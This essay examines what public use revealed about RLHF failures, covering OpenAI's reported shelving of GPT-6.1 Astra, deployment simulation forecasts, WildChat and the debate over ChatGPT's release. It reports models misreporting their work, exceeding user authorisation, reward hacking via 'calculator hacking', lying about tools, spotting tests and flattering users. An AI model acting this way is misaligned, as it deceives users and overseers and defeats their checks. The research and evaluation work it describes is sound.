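In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in ChatGPT and its coding product Codex in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes misreported what it had done, and it tended to go beyond what the user had authorised without asking. It was also better at finishing difficult tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to balance keeping an agent within its limits with letting it push through obstacles.

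Human feedback could have contributed to the inaccurate reports, since the model in Williams and colleagues' booking simulation learned from simulated users' ratings to claim success falsely. An automatic check that covered only the result, not the report, could produce the same behaviour. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI would look for the root cause and then use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour. Until OpenAI finds that cause, nobody can count GPT-6.1 Astra as a failure of RLHF.

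The decision does show that internal tests can lead a company to stop a launch. OpenAI had no measure of sycophancy before the GPT-4o update, but this time it had measured the behaviour that worried it. Better tests may not fully explain the decision, though. The attack on Hugging Face and other incidents had already brought OpenAI much unwelcome attention, and the company was calling for the industry to slow down.

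### What employees are likely to miss

Employees have a clear advantage over raters because they need the answers for their own work. Bai and colleagues include a conversation in which a researcher asked their assistant about a fault involving Kubernetes, a system that runs software on many computers. The assistant blamed Kubernetes for not passing on a shutdown signal. When the researcher pointed out that the documentation described this signal, the assistant replied that Kubernetes sent it only in certain configurations. This was wrong, because Kubernetes sends the signal by default. The researcher knew enough to question the assistant, but a beginner might have wasted time changing the wrong settings.

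The same expertise makes employees a poor guide to how the public will react. They know that models flatter people and make things up, so they are more likely to discount praise and check surprising claims. In the harmful conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied, users built on the model's confirmation. An employee who distrusts that confirmation is unlikely to do so, even if the model gives the same answer.

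The number of conversations is less of a problem. Suppose that 500 employees each have 20 conversations with a model on each of 20 working days, and that one conversation in 200 is about the employee's own life. The company would have 1,000 personal conversations in a month. If the model were sycophantic in 9 percent of them, the rate Anthropic found when people asked Claude for guidance, there would be about 90 examples, which is plenty to show that the model is sycophantic if somebody looks for them.

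But employees at an AI company use models mostly for code and research. Because their employer can read their conversations, they may avoid discussing a marriage or an illness, or choose their words carefully when they do. Rare harms would also be hard to find in such a small group. Even if employees became emotionally attached to a chatbot at the rate OpenAI estimated for ChatGPT users, a company of 500 would have less than one such person in an average week.

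### What outsiders get to see

A developer can compensate for some of these gaps because it controls the training. When an employee reports a strange answer, the developer can examine the full log, find which version first behaved that way and retrain the model with one reward removed. DeepMind, for example, compared Sparrow with and without the reward for following rules.

Other researchers benefit only if the company publishes what it learns. Bai and colleagues warned in 2022 that knowledge about the most advanced systems could remain "siloed within many independent organizations". They were especially concerned that companies would use customers' conversations for alignment research and then cite privacy as a reason not to share the data. They proposed keeping alignment data separate from commercial data so that companies could publish it. Anthropic released its helpfulness comparisons,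 which became part of the HH-RLHF collection that Bhattacharjee and colleagues analysed four years later.

OpenAI's 2026 accounts are harder to check. In its July post, OpenAI doesn't say how many incidents occurred or what share of them the new safeguards caught, and the press reports on GPT-6.1 Astra rely largely on Jain's description of the tests. Outsiders also need OpenAI to give them access before they can try GPT-6.1 Astra, whereas anyone with an account could try the flattering version of GPT-4o.

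## Can public chat data replace a company's private traffic?

The conversations people have with a commercial chatbot are the best evidence of how it behaves, but its developer keeps almost all of them private. Researchers have built public substitutes, either by running their own chatbots or by paying for people to use a commercial model. In June 2026, OpenAI compared one of these substitutes with its private traffic. The comparison gives a rough measure of how much outsiders lose without a company's logs.

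### Chatbots and collections run for research

Meta opened BlenderBot 3 to adults in the United States in August 2022, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The chatbot had 175 billion parameters, ran on a public web page, and could search the internet and remember what a user had told it. Shuster, Xu and colleagues argued in *BlenderBot 3* (2022) that paid workers' conversations are unlikely to match what people want from a chatbot. Supporters of the mass market make the same argument, but Meta's researchers used it to justify a research project, and they planned to publish users' conversations with the chatbot.

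They also worried that users might not care enough to give useful feedback, and that some might try to corrupt the model, as people had done with Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016. BlenderBot 3 could reveal little about RLHF itself, because Meta had fine-tuned it on example tasks instead of using RLHF. But the project shows that a developer could seek out real users for research before there was a mass market for chat assistants.

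Four other collections are more useful for studying RLHF. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) reports the figures for all of them except PRISM.

| Collection | Who took part | What it contains | What it can show about RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | About 13,500 volunteers | 46,283 conversations in which people also wrote and ranked the assistant's answers | What a reward model learns from volunteers' rankings |
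| PRISM | About 1,500 recruited people in 75 countries | Conversations with 21 models, ratings, and details about each person | Which people prefer which answers |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M, from the team behind Chatbot Arena | About 210,000 users | One million conversations; Chatbot Arena also collects votes between answers | How models answer, and what voters reward |
| WildChat | About 205,000 internet addresses | 1.04 million conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | How finished models behave with people who have their own purposes |

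Bhattacharjee and colleagues used Chatbot Arena's votes to show that its users rewarded agreement with invalid claims, and Wen and colleagues trained a reward model on such votes. WildChat is more useful for measuring how often a model fails, because its users came to use a chatbot, not to compare several. But its transcripts have no ratings, so they can't show which answers users liked.

Zhao and colleagues collected WildChat between April 2023 and May 2024 through two free chat services, one running on GPT-3.5 and the other on GPT-4. Users didn't need an account, but they had to agree twice to have their conversations published. The researchers removed names and other personal details, and replaced IP addresses with codes. They had to suspend the GPT-4 service from July to October 2023 for lack of money.

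The users differed from typical ChatGPT customers. About 16 percent of the IP addresses were in Russia and 10 percent in China, where OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT. In a sample of English conversations, 62 percent were requests for creative writing or similar help and 7 percent were about coding. A classifier flagged 6 percent of user messages as toxic, compared with 3 percent in a small sample from LMSYS-Chat-1M. Most of the toxic messages were sexual. The promise of anonymity may have attracted some of these users, and the consent form may have discouraged people with sensitive personal problems.

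Even so, outsiders could detect a change in a closed model from their own data. The share of toxic answers in WildChat fell sharply after June 2023, and Zhao and colleagues attribute most of this drop to an update that OpenAI released on 27 June. Outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had changed the training, added a filter or done both.

### How OpenAI replays conversations

The answers in WildChat come from models that are several years old, but researchers can study a newer model by having it write new answers in the same conversations. *WildChat-50m* (Feuer and Hegde, 2025) collected answers from more than 50 open models this way and used them to study training data. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) used replayed conversations to forecast failures. Two members of this OpenAI team, Marcus Williams and Micah Carroll, had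 led the 2024 study that trained chatbots on simulated users' ratings.

The method, deployment simulation, has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Give the new model the conversation up to that point and let it write the next answer.
3. Have an automated system search the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
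4. Have a grading model count each known kind of misbehaviour, using fixed instructions. These counts are the forecasts.
5. After release, apply the same instructions to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

Suppose a user asked GPT-5.2 about a rash and then asked whether she could skip the doctor. The researchers would give GPT-5.4 the conversation through her second question, including GPT-5.2's first answer, and grade only GPT-5.4's reply.

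The team tested the method on the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. All came from users who had allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. The team removed identifying information and left out business customers, employees, temporary chats and conversations with attached files.

The graders looked for 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven were types of content that OpenAI prohibits, such as hate or help with violent crime. The other nine were mostly forms of deception, such as inventing facts or claiming to have finished a task. No category was for sycophancy itself, and the closest were reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs and encouraging harmful emotional reliance.

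Real conversations have an advantage over most tests, because models often recognise a test and may behave differently when they do. When asked to identify tests, GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9 percent of examples from each conventional test as tests, compared with 5.4 percent of real conversations and 5.1 percent of replayed ones.

### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI already had a set of "challenging prompts", real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, covering nine categories of disallowed content. When the rate of one of these failures changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, deployment simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for the challenging prompts.

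Three of the challenging prompts' six misses were on extremism. No model gave extremist answers to those prompts, so the prompts predicted no change, which the researchers counted as a miss each time. Without extremism, deployment simulation scores 9 out of 10 and the challenging prompts score 7 out of 10. With all nine categories and changes of any size included, deployment simulation scores 20 out of 27 and the challenging prompts score 16 out of 27. Replaying ordinary conversations seems to work better, but the headline figures exaggerate the difference.

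A simpler way to forecast is to assume that the new model will fail as often as the old one. Before looking at the results for GPT-5.4, the team predicted that deployment simulation would beat this assumption. The simulation came closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, so the prediction was wrong. It did better in the categories where failure rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, coming closer in 8 of 11. But nobody knows in advance which rates will change, and choosing those categories afterwards puts a forecast of no change at a disadvantage.

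The table shows some of the GPT-5.4 results, in cases per 100,000 answers.

| Category | Real rate for GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Reinforcing delusional or similar beliefs | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |

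The method predicted a threefold rise in lying about tools, which would have been valuable to know before release, but it missed a roughly 2.5-fold rise in answers that encouraged emotional reliance. That miss is worrying if the method is to be used to predict the failures most closely related to flattery, although two categories are too few to show that it is generally worse at predicting them.

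Across the GPT-5 series, the typical forecast was much more accurate than the worst ones. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 6.7 in 100,000.

Before GPT-5.4's release, OpenAI published estimates in its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) that imply about 47 in every 100,000 answers would break its harassment policy. The company expected the real rate to be lower because other safeguards would stop some of these answers. Williams and colleagues later measured a rate of 63 per 100,000. The team had changed its methods in the meantime, so the two figures may not be strictly comparable, but the estimate was still a useful rough guide.

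The change in methods also affects how much weight the formal test deserves. Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, improved the simulation after GPT-5.4 came out, and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before any of them looked at the results. They then corrected two mistakes in their comparisons that had both made deployment simulation look better than it was. They report all three versions, and none showed a statistically significant improvement over assuming no change.

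Good forecasts also don't show that the grading was right. The same kind of grader judged both the replayed and the real answers. If it missed nine out of ten subtly manipulative answers in each set, the two rates would match, but both would be far too low.

### When a search is really a calculation

The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for information. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

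The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1. OpenAI classes it as reward hacking, and its GPT-5.4 system card describes it as using a calculator tool to avoid citations. Training probably rewarded GPT-5.1 for using the web tool without properly checking whether it had looked anything up. Multiplying two numbers in the browser would then have been an easier way to earn the reward than finding and citing a source. If so, the problem was a badly specified reward, and raters' preferences may have had nothing to do with it.

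A customer would have had little chance of noticing calculator hacking, because the answer could be correct and the interface showed that the model had used the web. OpenAI later simulated GPT-5.1's release with conversations from GPT-5, and an automated search for new misbehaviour found the problem. OpenAI could therefore have discovered it before any customer used GPT-5.1. But this is a single case, the behaviour was fairly common, and the team already knew about it when they ran the simulation.

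To find out why some forecasts were so far off, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, which should have produced about the same rates as the real traffic. The rates differed in the categories with the largest errors, so those errors came mainly from the replay. The researchers suspect the main cause was running the model through different software from that used to serve customers, which they have since corrected. With a perfect replay, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

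This is encouraging for public data because it suggests that slightly outdated conversations are less of a problem than an unrealistic test environment. However, the conversations came from the same product, only a few months apart. Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the method would still work after a major change in what a model can do.

### Replaying employees' coding sessions

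Replaying is harder when a model works as an agent, because each step depends on files, programs and websites that may have changed since. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

OpenAI tried to solve this with about 120,000 coding sessions in which its employees had used GPT-5.4. The researchers had GPT-5.5 continue the sessions while another model simulated the tools' responses. They gave the simulating model the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool responses, and read-only access to some online services.

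The researchers tested realism by showing another model, the judge, the real and simulated versions of a session and asking which was real. The judge chose the simulated version 11.6 percent of the time when the imitating model had no extra help, and 49.5 percent of the time when it had all four kinds. A judge that could not tell the versions apart would choose the simulated one about 50 percent of the time. The researchers had tuned the instructions for both models over eight rounds, so a different judge might find the simulation easier to spot.

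When GPT-5.4 continued its own sessions, it misbehaved about as often as it had in reality. The forecasts for GPT-5.5 were higher in most categories. Comparing those forecasts with GPT-5.5's behaviour after release would have been a stronger test. Still, the experiment shows that a developer can use the method without customers, at least for the kind of work its employees do. It would be much less useful for forecasting how the public will talk about illness or divorce.

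### Replaying WildChat instead

The OpenAI team then tested whether outsiders could use the method. They took 100,000 random WildChat conversations, had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 write new final answers, and compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in ChatGPT's real traffic. The estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with OpenAI's recent private conversations.

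If the true rate of a failure were 20 in 100,000, an average-sized error would put the private estimate at about 11 or 35 and the WildChat estimate at about 8 or 49. Both estimates would be accurate enough to tell a rare problem from a common one, but not to establish whether a problem had become 50 percent worse since last year.

WildChat also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in a given category 63.9 percent of the time. That is better than chance, but an outsider relying on it would pick the wrong model more than a third of the time. It is probably more accurate when the models differ more.

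Outsiders also usually can't read the full reasoning that the models in these tests write before they answer, because companies keep it private. OpenAI's graders could read it, which matters for detecting some kinds of deception. "Fabricated facts", for example, means that a model presents something as true after indicating in its reasoning that it is not. A grader who sees only the answer may recognise that it is false but can't tell whether the model had treated it as false.

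The researchers therefore repeated the grading without the reasoning. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, did the same with two more models. Their average errors are larger than those in the researchers' paper, and the two sets of figures should not be mixed.

| | Paper | Blog post |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | The same three, plus o3 and GPT-5 |
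| Average error on misalignment, with the reasoning | 2.5 times | 3.6 times |
| Average error on misalignment, without it | 3.1 times | 4.0 times |

In both analyses, hiding the reasoning made the estimates somewhat worse but not useless. The difference in the paper was not statistically significant. In the blog post, forecasts of how often models hid their uncertainty worsened most, with errors about three times larger.

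Sheahan and Carroll also found that GPT-5.1 did calculator hacking about as often on WildChat conversations as in real use. Old conversations can therefore reveal a failure that did not exist when people wrote them. An outside researcher with early access to GPT-5.1 and a good way of searching its answers might have found calculator hacking before release.

WildChat did much worse on the six categories that Sheahan and Carroll considered most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished a task. They report errors about 37 times larger than in the other categories. That figure can't be on the same scale as their average of 3.6 times for misalignment, because most of the misalignment categories are in this group and a perfect forecast counts as 1. A few enormous errors probably account for most of the gap, so its size is less trustworthy than the finding that WildChat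 did worse on these categories. That finding makes sense, because WildChat contains few tasks with tools and mostly short conversations. About two thirds of the conversations they used had no more than two user messages, and 3 percent consisted only of a greeting.

All the failures in the GPT-5.4 test occurred in fewer than 1 percent of answers. Flattery can be far more common, as Anthropic found when people asked Claude for personal guidance, so WildChat might be more useful for comparing how much two models flatter people. Nobody in these studies tested that, and graders would first need a good definition of flattery. But WildChat had been public for almost a year when OpenAI released the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, so outsiders already had realistic conversations to test it on.

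### Whether the result applies to other companies

OpenAI tested its own method on its own models, using its own model as the grader. It published unfavourable results, including the failed prediction and the 21-fold error, which makes the work more credible. But outsiders can't repeat the most important comparison because they don't have the private traffic. WildChat consists of conversations with older OpenAI models, so it may also predict OpenAI's failures better than other companies' failures.

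Sheahan and Carroll began to test this by having 15 models from four developers answer 10,000 WildChat prompts. GPT-5.4 judged whether each answer contained anything misaligned. They then compared the resulting ranking of 11 of the models with their scores on Petri, Anthropic's tool for provoking serious misbehaviour in invented conversations. The order was the same for 53 of the 55 possible pairs of models.

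That is impressive agreement between a collection of everyday requests and a tool designed to find serious dangers. But both methods may only be measuring general quality, since a model that makes things up or follows instructions badly would do poorly on either. Sheahan and Carroll also acknowledge that GPT-5.4 might favour OpenAI's models. They got almost the same ranking with o3 as the judge, but o3 is an OpenAI model too. Agreement with another artificial test also doesn't show how often customers of the other companies encounter these failures. Those companies could find out by comparing WildChat forecasts with their own traffic, and publish only the rates, as OpenAI did.

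### What one replayed answer leaves out

A replay stops after one answer, so it cannot show what the user would have said next. In the rash example, it might show that GPT-5.4 wrongly reassured the woman, but not whether she stayed at home or came back the next day for more reassurance. OpenAI's team tried simulating several turns in early experiments and found that this did not meaningfully improve its forecasts. Extra turns may not help for most of the 20 categories, but the damage in the delusional spirals that Moore and colleagues studied built up over thousands of messages.

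Replaying old conversations may also understate a new model's flattery because the earlier answers in each conversation come from its predecessor. If the predecessor was frank, the user may have dropped a bad idea before the new model takes over. A company can study such effects by following the same users over time. WildChat's hashed IP addresses might let researchers link some conversations from the same person, but addresses change, and only 3.7 percent of the conversations have more than ten turns.

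OpenAI now tests some longer conversations separately, using artificial users who respond to the model. GPT-5.4 did better than its predecessors on the mental health versions of these tests. In real traffic, answers that reinforced delusional or similar beliefs were still very rare, but no rarer than with GPT-5.2. The two measurements are different, and the artificial users were deliberately difficult, so an improvement on the tests may not appear in ordinary conversations.

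Rare failures are hard to measure even with private data. OpenAI does not expect its replays to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A larger public collection would let outsiders measure rarer failures than they can now, but a red team can look for such failures directly.

Private traffic also records settings that outsiders cannot see. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports that the company's first clue to why its models kept mentioning goblins was that they did so especially often for users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality.

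### How independent WildChat is of the mass market

WildChat lets outsiders study a chatbot without its developer's logs, but Zhao and colleagues built it by offering free access to commercial models that were already famous. A research service running an unknown model in 2021 might have struggled to attract 200,000 people. BlenderBot 3 better shows what researchers could do before ChatGPT, although it had the backing of one of the world's largest technology companies.

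The mass market also influenced what people wrote. Many WildChat users pasted in jailbreaks they had found on social media. Zhao and colleagues counted 2,337 uses of one called "Do Anything Now", which produced a toxic answer about 16 percent of the time. Another jailbreak did so 71 percent of the time. Fewer of these prompts would have circulated without a large public trying to get around ChatGPT's restrictions.

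The WildChat researchers did not need a consumer product to collect conversations. They bought access to the models through OpenAI's API, which OpenAI could have sold without launching ChatGPT, and collected the conversations through their own web page. With enough money, a university or public institute could do the same with a new model, and also pay for longer conversations and work with tools, both of which WildChat mostly lacks.

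## Would the lessons have come as soon without ChatGPT, and at what cost?

Researchers had ways to find RLHF's failures without a consumer chatbot, but they may not have found them as early, and companies may not have acted on the findings. OpenAI has argued since 2023 that developers need to learn from public use to make their models safe. Critics reply that this approach exposes people to failures before anyone has fixed them, and that ChatGPT pushed companies into a race. Nobody can test what would have happened without ChatGPT, so much of the evidence consists of dates and informed guesses.

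### OpenAI's argument for releasing models

OpenAI made part of its argument in *Our approach to AI safety*, published in April 2023, a month after GPT-4 came out. It said it had spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer before release, but that what it could learn in a laboratory was limited because it could not predict all the ways people would use or abuse a model.

In March 2025, OpenAI made a broader argument in *How we think about safety and alignment*. It had once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any cognitive task at least as well as a person, to arrive in a sudden jump. In that case, a developer could only practise being careful beforehand. OpenAI now expected a series of gradually more useful systems, so it could make each one safer by learning from the one before. Releasing them in stages would also give society time to adapt. OpenAI called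 ChatGPT's release a "Rorschach test", because people who expected a jump thought it had made AGI more dangerous, while people who expected gradual progress saw it as a chance to learn.

These two benefits require very different numbers of users. A few thousand varied users can surprise a developer with how they use a model, but society can't adapt to a chatbot that so few people have tried. Adaptation is therefore the better argument for a mass market, but there is little sign that people have adapted to flattery. Years after ChatGPT's release, participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments still rated flattering models as objective about as often as frank ones. People may have adapted in other ways, for example by checking facts more often. Researchers could test this with a yearly survey that presents the same flattering and false answers to new groups of people.

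OpenAI also allows for other ways of learning. It says it tests for some dangerous behaviour in secure environments and may limit some future models to trusted users. It warns that lessons from earlier models or other training methods may not hold for later systems. If so, some of what the company learned from ChatGPT's first users may already be out of date.

### What the critics said

OpenAI attributed its caution over GPT-2 in 2019 to expecting a sudden jump. Miles Brundage, the company's former head of policy research, who had been closely involved in that release, objected that OpenAI had released GPT-2 gradually and shared lessons at each step, and that this was already iterative deployment (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*). He worried that the company's new account shifted the burden of proof, so that anybody who wanted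 to delay a release would need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

OpenAI released the GPT-4o update seven weeks later. Expert testers had sensed that something was slightly off. Developers often have this kind of evidence about a failure of RLHF before release, but it could never meet the standard Brundage described.

Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases models often and changes little each time. He doubted that OpenAI's changes would always be so small. The GPT-4o update suggests that small changes mainly help developers undo mistakes. OpenAI thought the change was subtle, and it could restore the previous version within about a day of deciding to, but the new model had already reached the public.

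Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of AI, called OpenAI's approach "reckless experimenting on the public". ChatGPT's users had not agreed to take part in a study of how flattery affects them. Researchers who experiment on people ask for consent, and they can screen out vulnerable people and follow up afterwards.

Before ChatGPT came out, researchers had also published evidence of much of what the public later ran into, including raters' shortcuts, overoptimization and needless refusals. This research weakens the claim that only a release could have revealed the failures, although critics who cite it still have to explain why companies did so little with it.

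### The dispute over ChatGPT and the race

Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 and led its language-model work for a time before leaving in early 2021. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, published two months after ChatGPT's release, Christiano (2023) defended his RLHF work against people who thought it had done more harm than good.

When he began, most researchers he talked to thought that training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they had little interest in what might go wrong with it. He wanted to get the basic method working so that people would work on its harder problems, such as actions whose consequences nobody can easily evaluate. He also thought researchers could learn more from a working system than from arguing about how one might fail. None of these reasons for building and studying a system requires selling it.

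Christiano also answered the objection that RLHF makes AI more profitable and so hastens dangerous systems. He thought RLHF had mattered little to companies' revenue so far, because training models to imitate good examples worked nearly as well. He also thought somebody would have adopted it anyway as it became more valuable. Holding it back could backfire, in his view, since people would underestimate AI for longer and then rush to catch up.

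Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where this discussion took place, found this hard to believe so soon after ChatGPT's success. He thought RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He guessed that ChatGPT had been worth about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, because it raised OpenAI's value and set off a race between Google and Microsoft.

Christiano gave more credit to the way OpenAI had designed and released ChatGPT. Ordinary people had not noticed how good language models had become, and now they could talk to one directly. He argued that they would have noticed anyway, probably by the time GPT-4 came out. He still thought it was reasonable to call the release of ChatGPT a "really destructive decision", but not to treat all $10 billion as money that would otherwise never have gone into AI.

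Part of this disagreement was about definitions. Habryka was counting all investment in AI, including spending inside companies such as Google, and guessed that the total for 2023 would be $200 billion to $500 billion. Christiano was willing to accept that ChatGPT had added $10 billion to a total that large, an increase of 2 to 5 percent.

They still disagreed about how much sooner AGI would arrive as a result. Christiano guessed that 2 to 5 percent more investment would bring it forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. Allowing for everything else, he estimated that ChatGPT's release brought AGI forward by one to four weeks. Habryka thought the extra money would go more directly into building AGI than most AI spending does, making it perhaps three to five times as harmful. Multiplying Christiano's one or two weeks by three to five gives 3 to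 10 weeks. Habryka also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race far more intense, and arrived at 8 to 16 weeks.

Other commenters questioned the inputs. One thought that the major companies could usefully spend only about $50 billion on AI in 2023, which would make $10 billion a much larger share. Another comment raised an earlier estimate of ChatGPT's impact by 50% after Reuters reported that it had probably reached 100 million monthly users in January. People also disagreed about regulation. Habryka feared it would be harder to pass once Google and Microsoft were both committed to AI. Another commenter thought that big companies might welcome rules their smaller rivals could not afford, and that a worried public might support them.

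All these figures are rough guesses, as the people who gave them said. Christiano attributed some of the disagreement to temperament, since he tends to think that technology follows from fundamentals, while Habryka thinks chance plays a larger part. Better evidence would come from the AI budgets that large companies drew up for 2023 before ChatGPT appeared. Sharp increases in the following months would support Habryka if the companies gave ChatGPT as the reason, but Christiano if they had already planned most of the increase.

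Why ChatGPT became popular also affects what it could teach about RLHF. A few days before its release, OpenAI had put text-davinci-003, another model trained with RLHF, in its API. One person in the thread found it roughly as good as ChatGPT, and another credited the free and convenient chat page for most of the excitement. Others disagreed, including someone who had tested the previous API model and found ChatGPT much better at dialogue. If the interface made most of the difference, researchers with an API account could already have studied a very similar model, and ChatGPT mainly added a large audience.

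### What a delay would have changed

Anthropic held Claude back in 2022, saying it feared starting an arms race. According to *Timeline of AI safety*, an online chronology, ChatGPT's release then started one, with Anthropic among the participants. Claude had finished training about three months before ChatGPT came out, so Anthropic's decision to wait delayed the race by about three months at most. It may not have delayed the race at all, because few people had heard of Anthropic and a launch might have attracted little attention.

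It is hard to say how long other companies would have waited. In an interview excerpted in *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*, OpenAI's chief executive says the pieces "were there for a while", apparently meaning the pieces of a chatbot like ChatGPT. He says OpenAI had tried to get others to build it and went ahead itself when they didn't. This suggests that somebody could have launched such a product earlier, but that nobody else was about to. OpenAI's own rules may be part of the reason, since a commenter on the transcript points out that the company had long banned most of the interesting uses of chatbots.

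If Christiano was right about GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, then ChatGPT brought the public's discovery of chatbots forward by about 15 weeks. The most important lessons about RLHF took far longer to learn. GPT-4o's sycophantic update came 29 months after ChatGPT's launch, and OpenAI's estimates of how many users showed signs of psychosis or suicidal intent came six months after that.

OpenAI had plenty of customers during those years, but it didn't test for sycophancy in its release process or search its conversations for distress. A company that launched its first chatbot in March 2023 and did both from the start could have learned the same lessons sooner than OpenAI did.

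A delay of several years would have been different, because researchers would have had no records of long-term use to study. But Anthropic's experience suggests that no company could have arranged such a delay by itself. It would have taken a law or an agreement between the leading developers.

### How much later research owed to the products

Research published since 2022 is imperfect evidence of what researchers could have done without ChatGPT, because much of it relied on consumer products. Williams and colleagues used Claude to write the situations for their simulated users. Wen and colleagues trained one of their models on votes from Chatbot Arena, and Moore and colleagues studied the chat histories of people harmed by chatbots. Even open models that no company sells may have been trained on text from commercial chatbots.

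Some of the lessons depended on consumer chatbots much more than others. Moore's study would have been impossible without people who used chatbots heavily for their own reasons, whereas OpenAI's researchers had measured overoptimization two years before ChatGPT. Williams's simulation falls in between. It needed a model that could convincingly play a user, and InstructGPT, which OpenAI was already selling access to in early 2022, might not have been good enough.

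Somebody could test this by repeating the simulation with models from before ChatGPT, training an open model from early 2022 and having another of the same age play the users. The models need to be that old because newer ones have probably been trained on chatbot transcripts and articles about sycophancy. If the trained model still learned to encourage gamblers and drinkers, researchers could have made the discovery without ChatGPT. If the simulated users were too incoherent to train on, the discovery required better models, though not necessarily ones sold to the public.

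Such a test would not show whether anyone would have had the money or the interest. To judge that, we would need to know how much developers, universities and grant-makers spent each year from 2020 onwards on studying RLHF's failures. A sharp rise in 2023 would suggest that ChatGPT helped, but models were also improving quickly, and some of the money would have come anyway. It would help to know what reasons the funders gave at the time.

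### Known failures that nobody fixes

A developer can know about a failure for years without fixing it when no rule requires anyone to act. OpenAI was already studying emotional reliance when it launched the sycophantic GPT-4o, but that research was not part of its release process. In 2022, the company had similarly admitted that it took longer to deal with some kinds of misuse because it had no clear policy on them.

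Public anger can change this quickly. Within about a week of launching the GPT-4o update, OpenAI had withdrawn it and promised to treat sycophancy as a reason to block future launches. By contrast, customers could hardly have noticed calculator hacking, the fake web searches that began with GPT-5.1. It was still present in GPT-5.4, although OpenAI knew about it by then. OpenAI may have considered it less urgent because the answers could be correct.

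Companies sometimes act without complaints from customers. Anthropic reduced its assistants' needless refusals in 2022, before it had a product. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before the public could use it, although earlier incidents had brought the company bad publicity. Public pressure is also unreliable, because people seldom complain about a failure they enjoy, such as flattery.

To measure the effect of public pressure, a researcher would need to compare failures of similar seriousness using three dates for each: when staff first recorded it, when the public began to complain, and when the company fixed it. If a typical company fixed the failures that reached the newspapers in two weeks and the others in eight months, public pressure would be a large part of what a mass market contributes. If both took about two months, public pressure would matter little.

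Developers hold most of these records, so an independent auditor would have to collect them. Casper and colleagues argue that a lasting commitment to openness, such as with auditors, would make RLHF research safer. An auditor with the power to delay a release could also provide some of the pressure that now comes from angry customers and journalists.

### What the research routes cost

Paying participants is fairly cheap. OpenAI and MIT paid people $100 each to complete their 28-day trial, so 981 participants cost less than $100,000. At the rates Anthropic paid in its 2022 red-teaming study, almost 39,000 attacks would have cost about $60,000 to $75,000. Rare harms are much more expensive to study. At $100 per person, a trial large enough to include a hundred people with possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week would need about 143,000 participants and cost $14 million.

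Even that is small compared with the amounts Christiano and Habryka discuss. Building an advanced model to study costs more, and customers help pay for it. Without them, investors, governments or charities would have to pay more. Calculating how much more would require developers' accounts showing what each model cost to train and how much of that money came from sales of earlier models.

Research inside a company can also stay secret. An auditor collecting dates to study public pressure could measure this problem by also recording when outsiders first learned of each failure. If they learned of it long after the company did, other developers would have had to discover the same failure for themselves, perhaps after releasing a model that had it.

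Research studies can also harm participants. DeepMind tried to limit this harm by collecting less data on some of Sparrow's rules, and Luettgau and colleagues by intercepting harmful replies. Following participants for longer than Luettgau's two to three weeks, and recording every bad outcome as drug trials do, would show how much harm such studies cause.

A trial would have to be very dangerous to do as much harm as a faulty product. ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in April 2025 outnumbered Luettgau's 2,302 participants by more than 200,000 to one. Even if taking part in the trial had been a hundred times as risky as using ChatGPT, ChatGPT would have done about 2,000 times as much harm in total.

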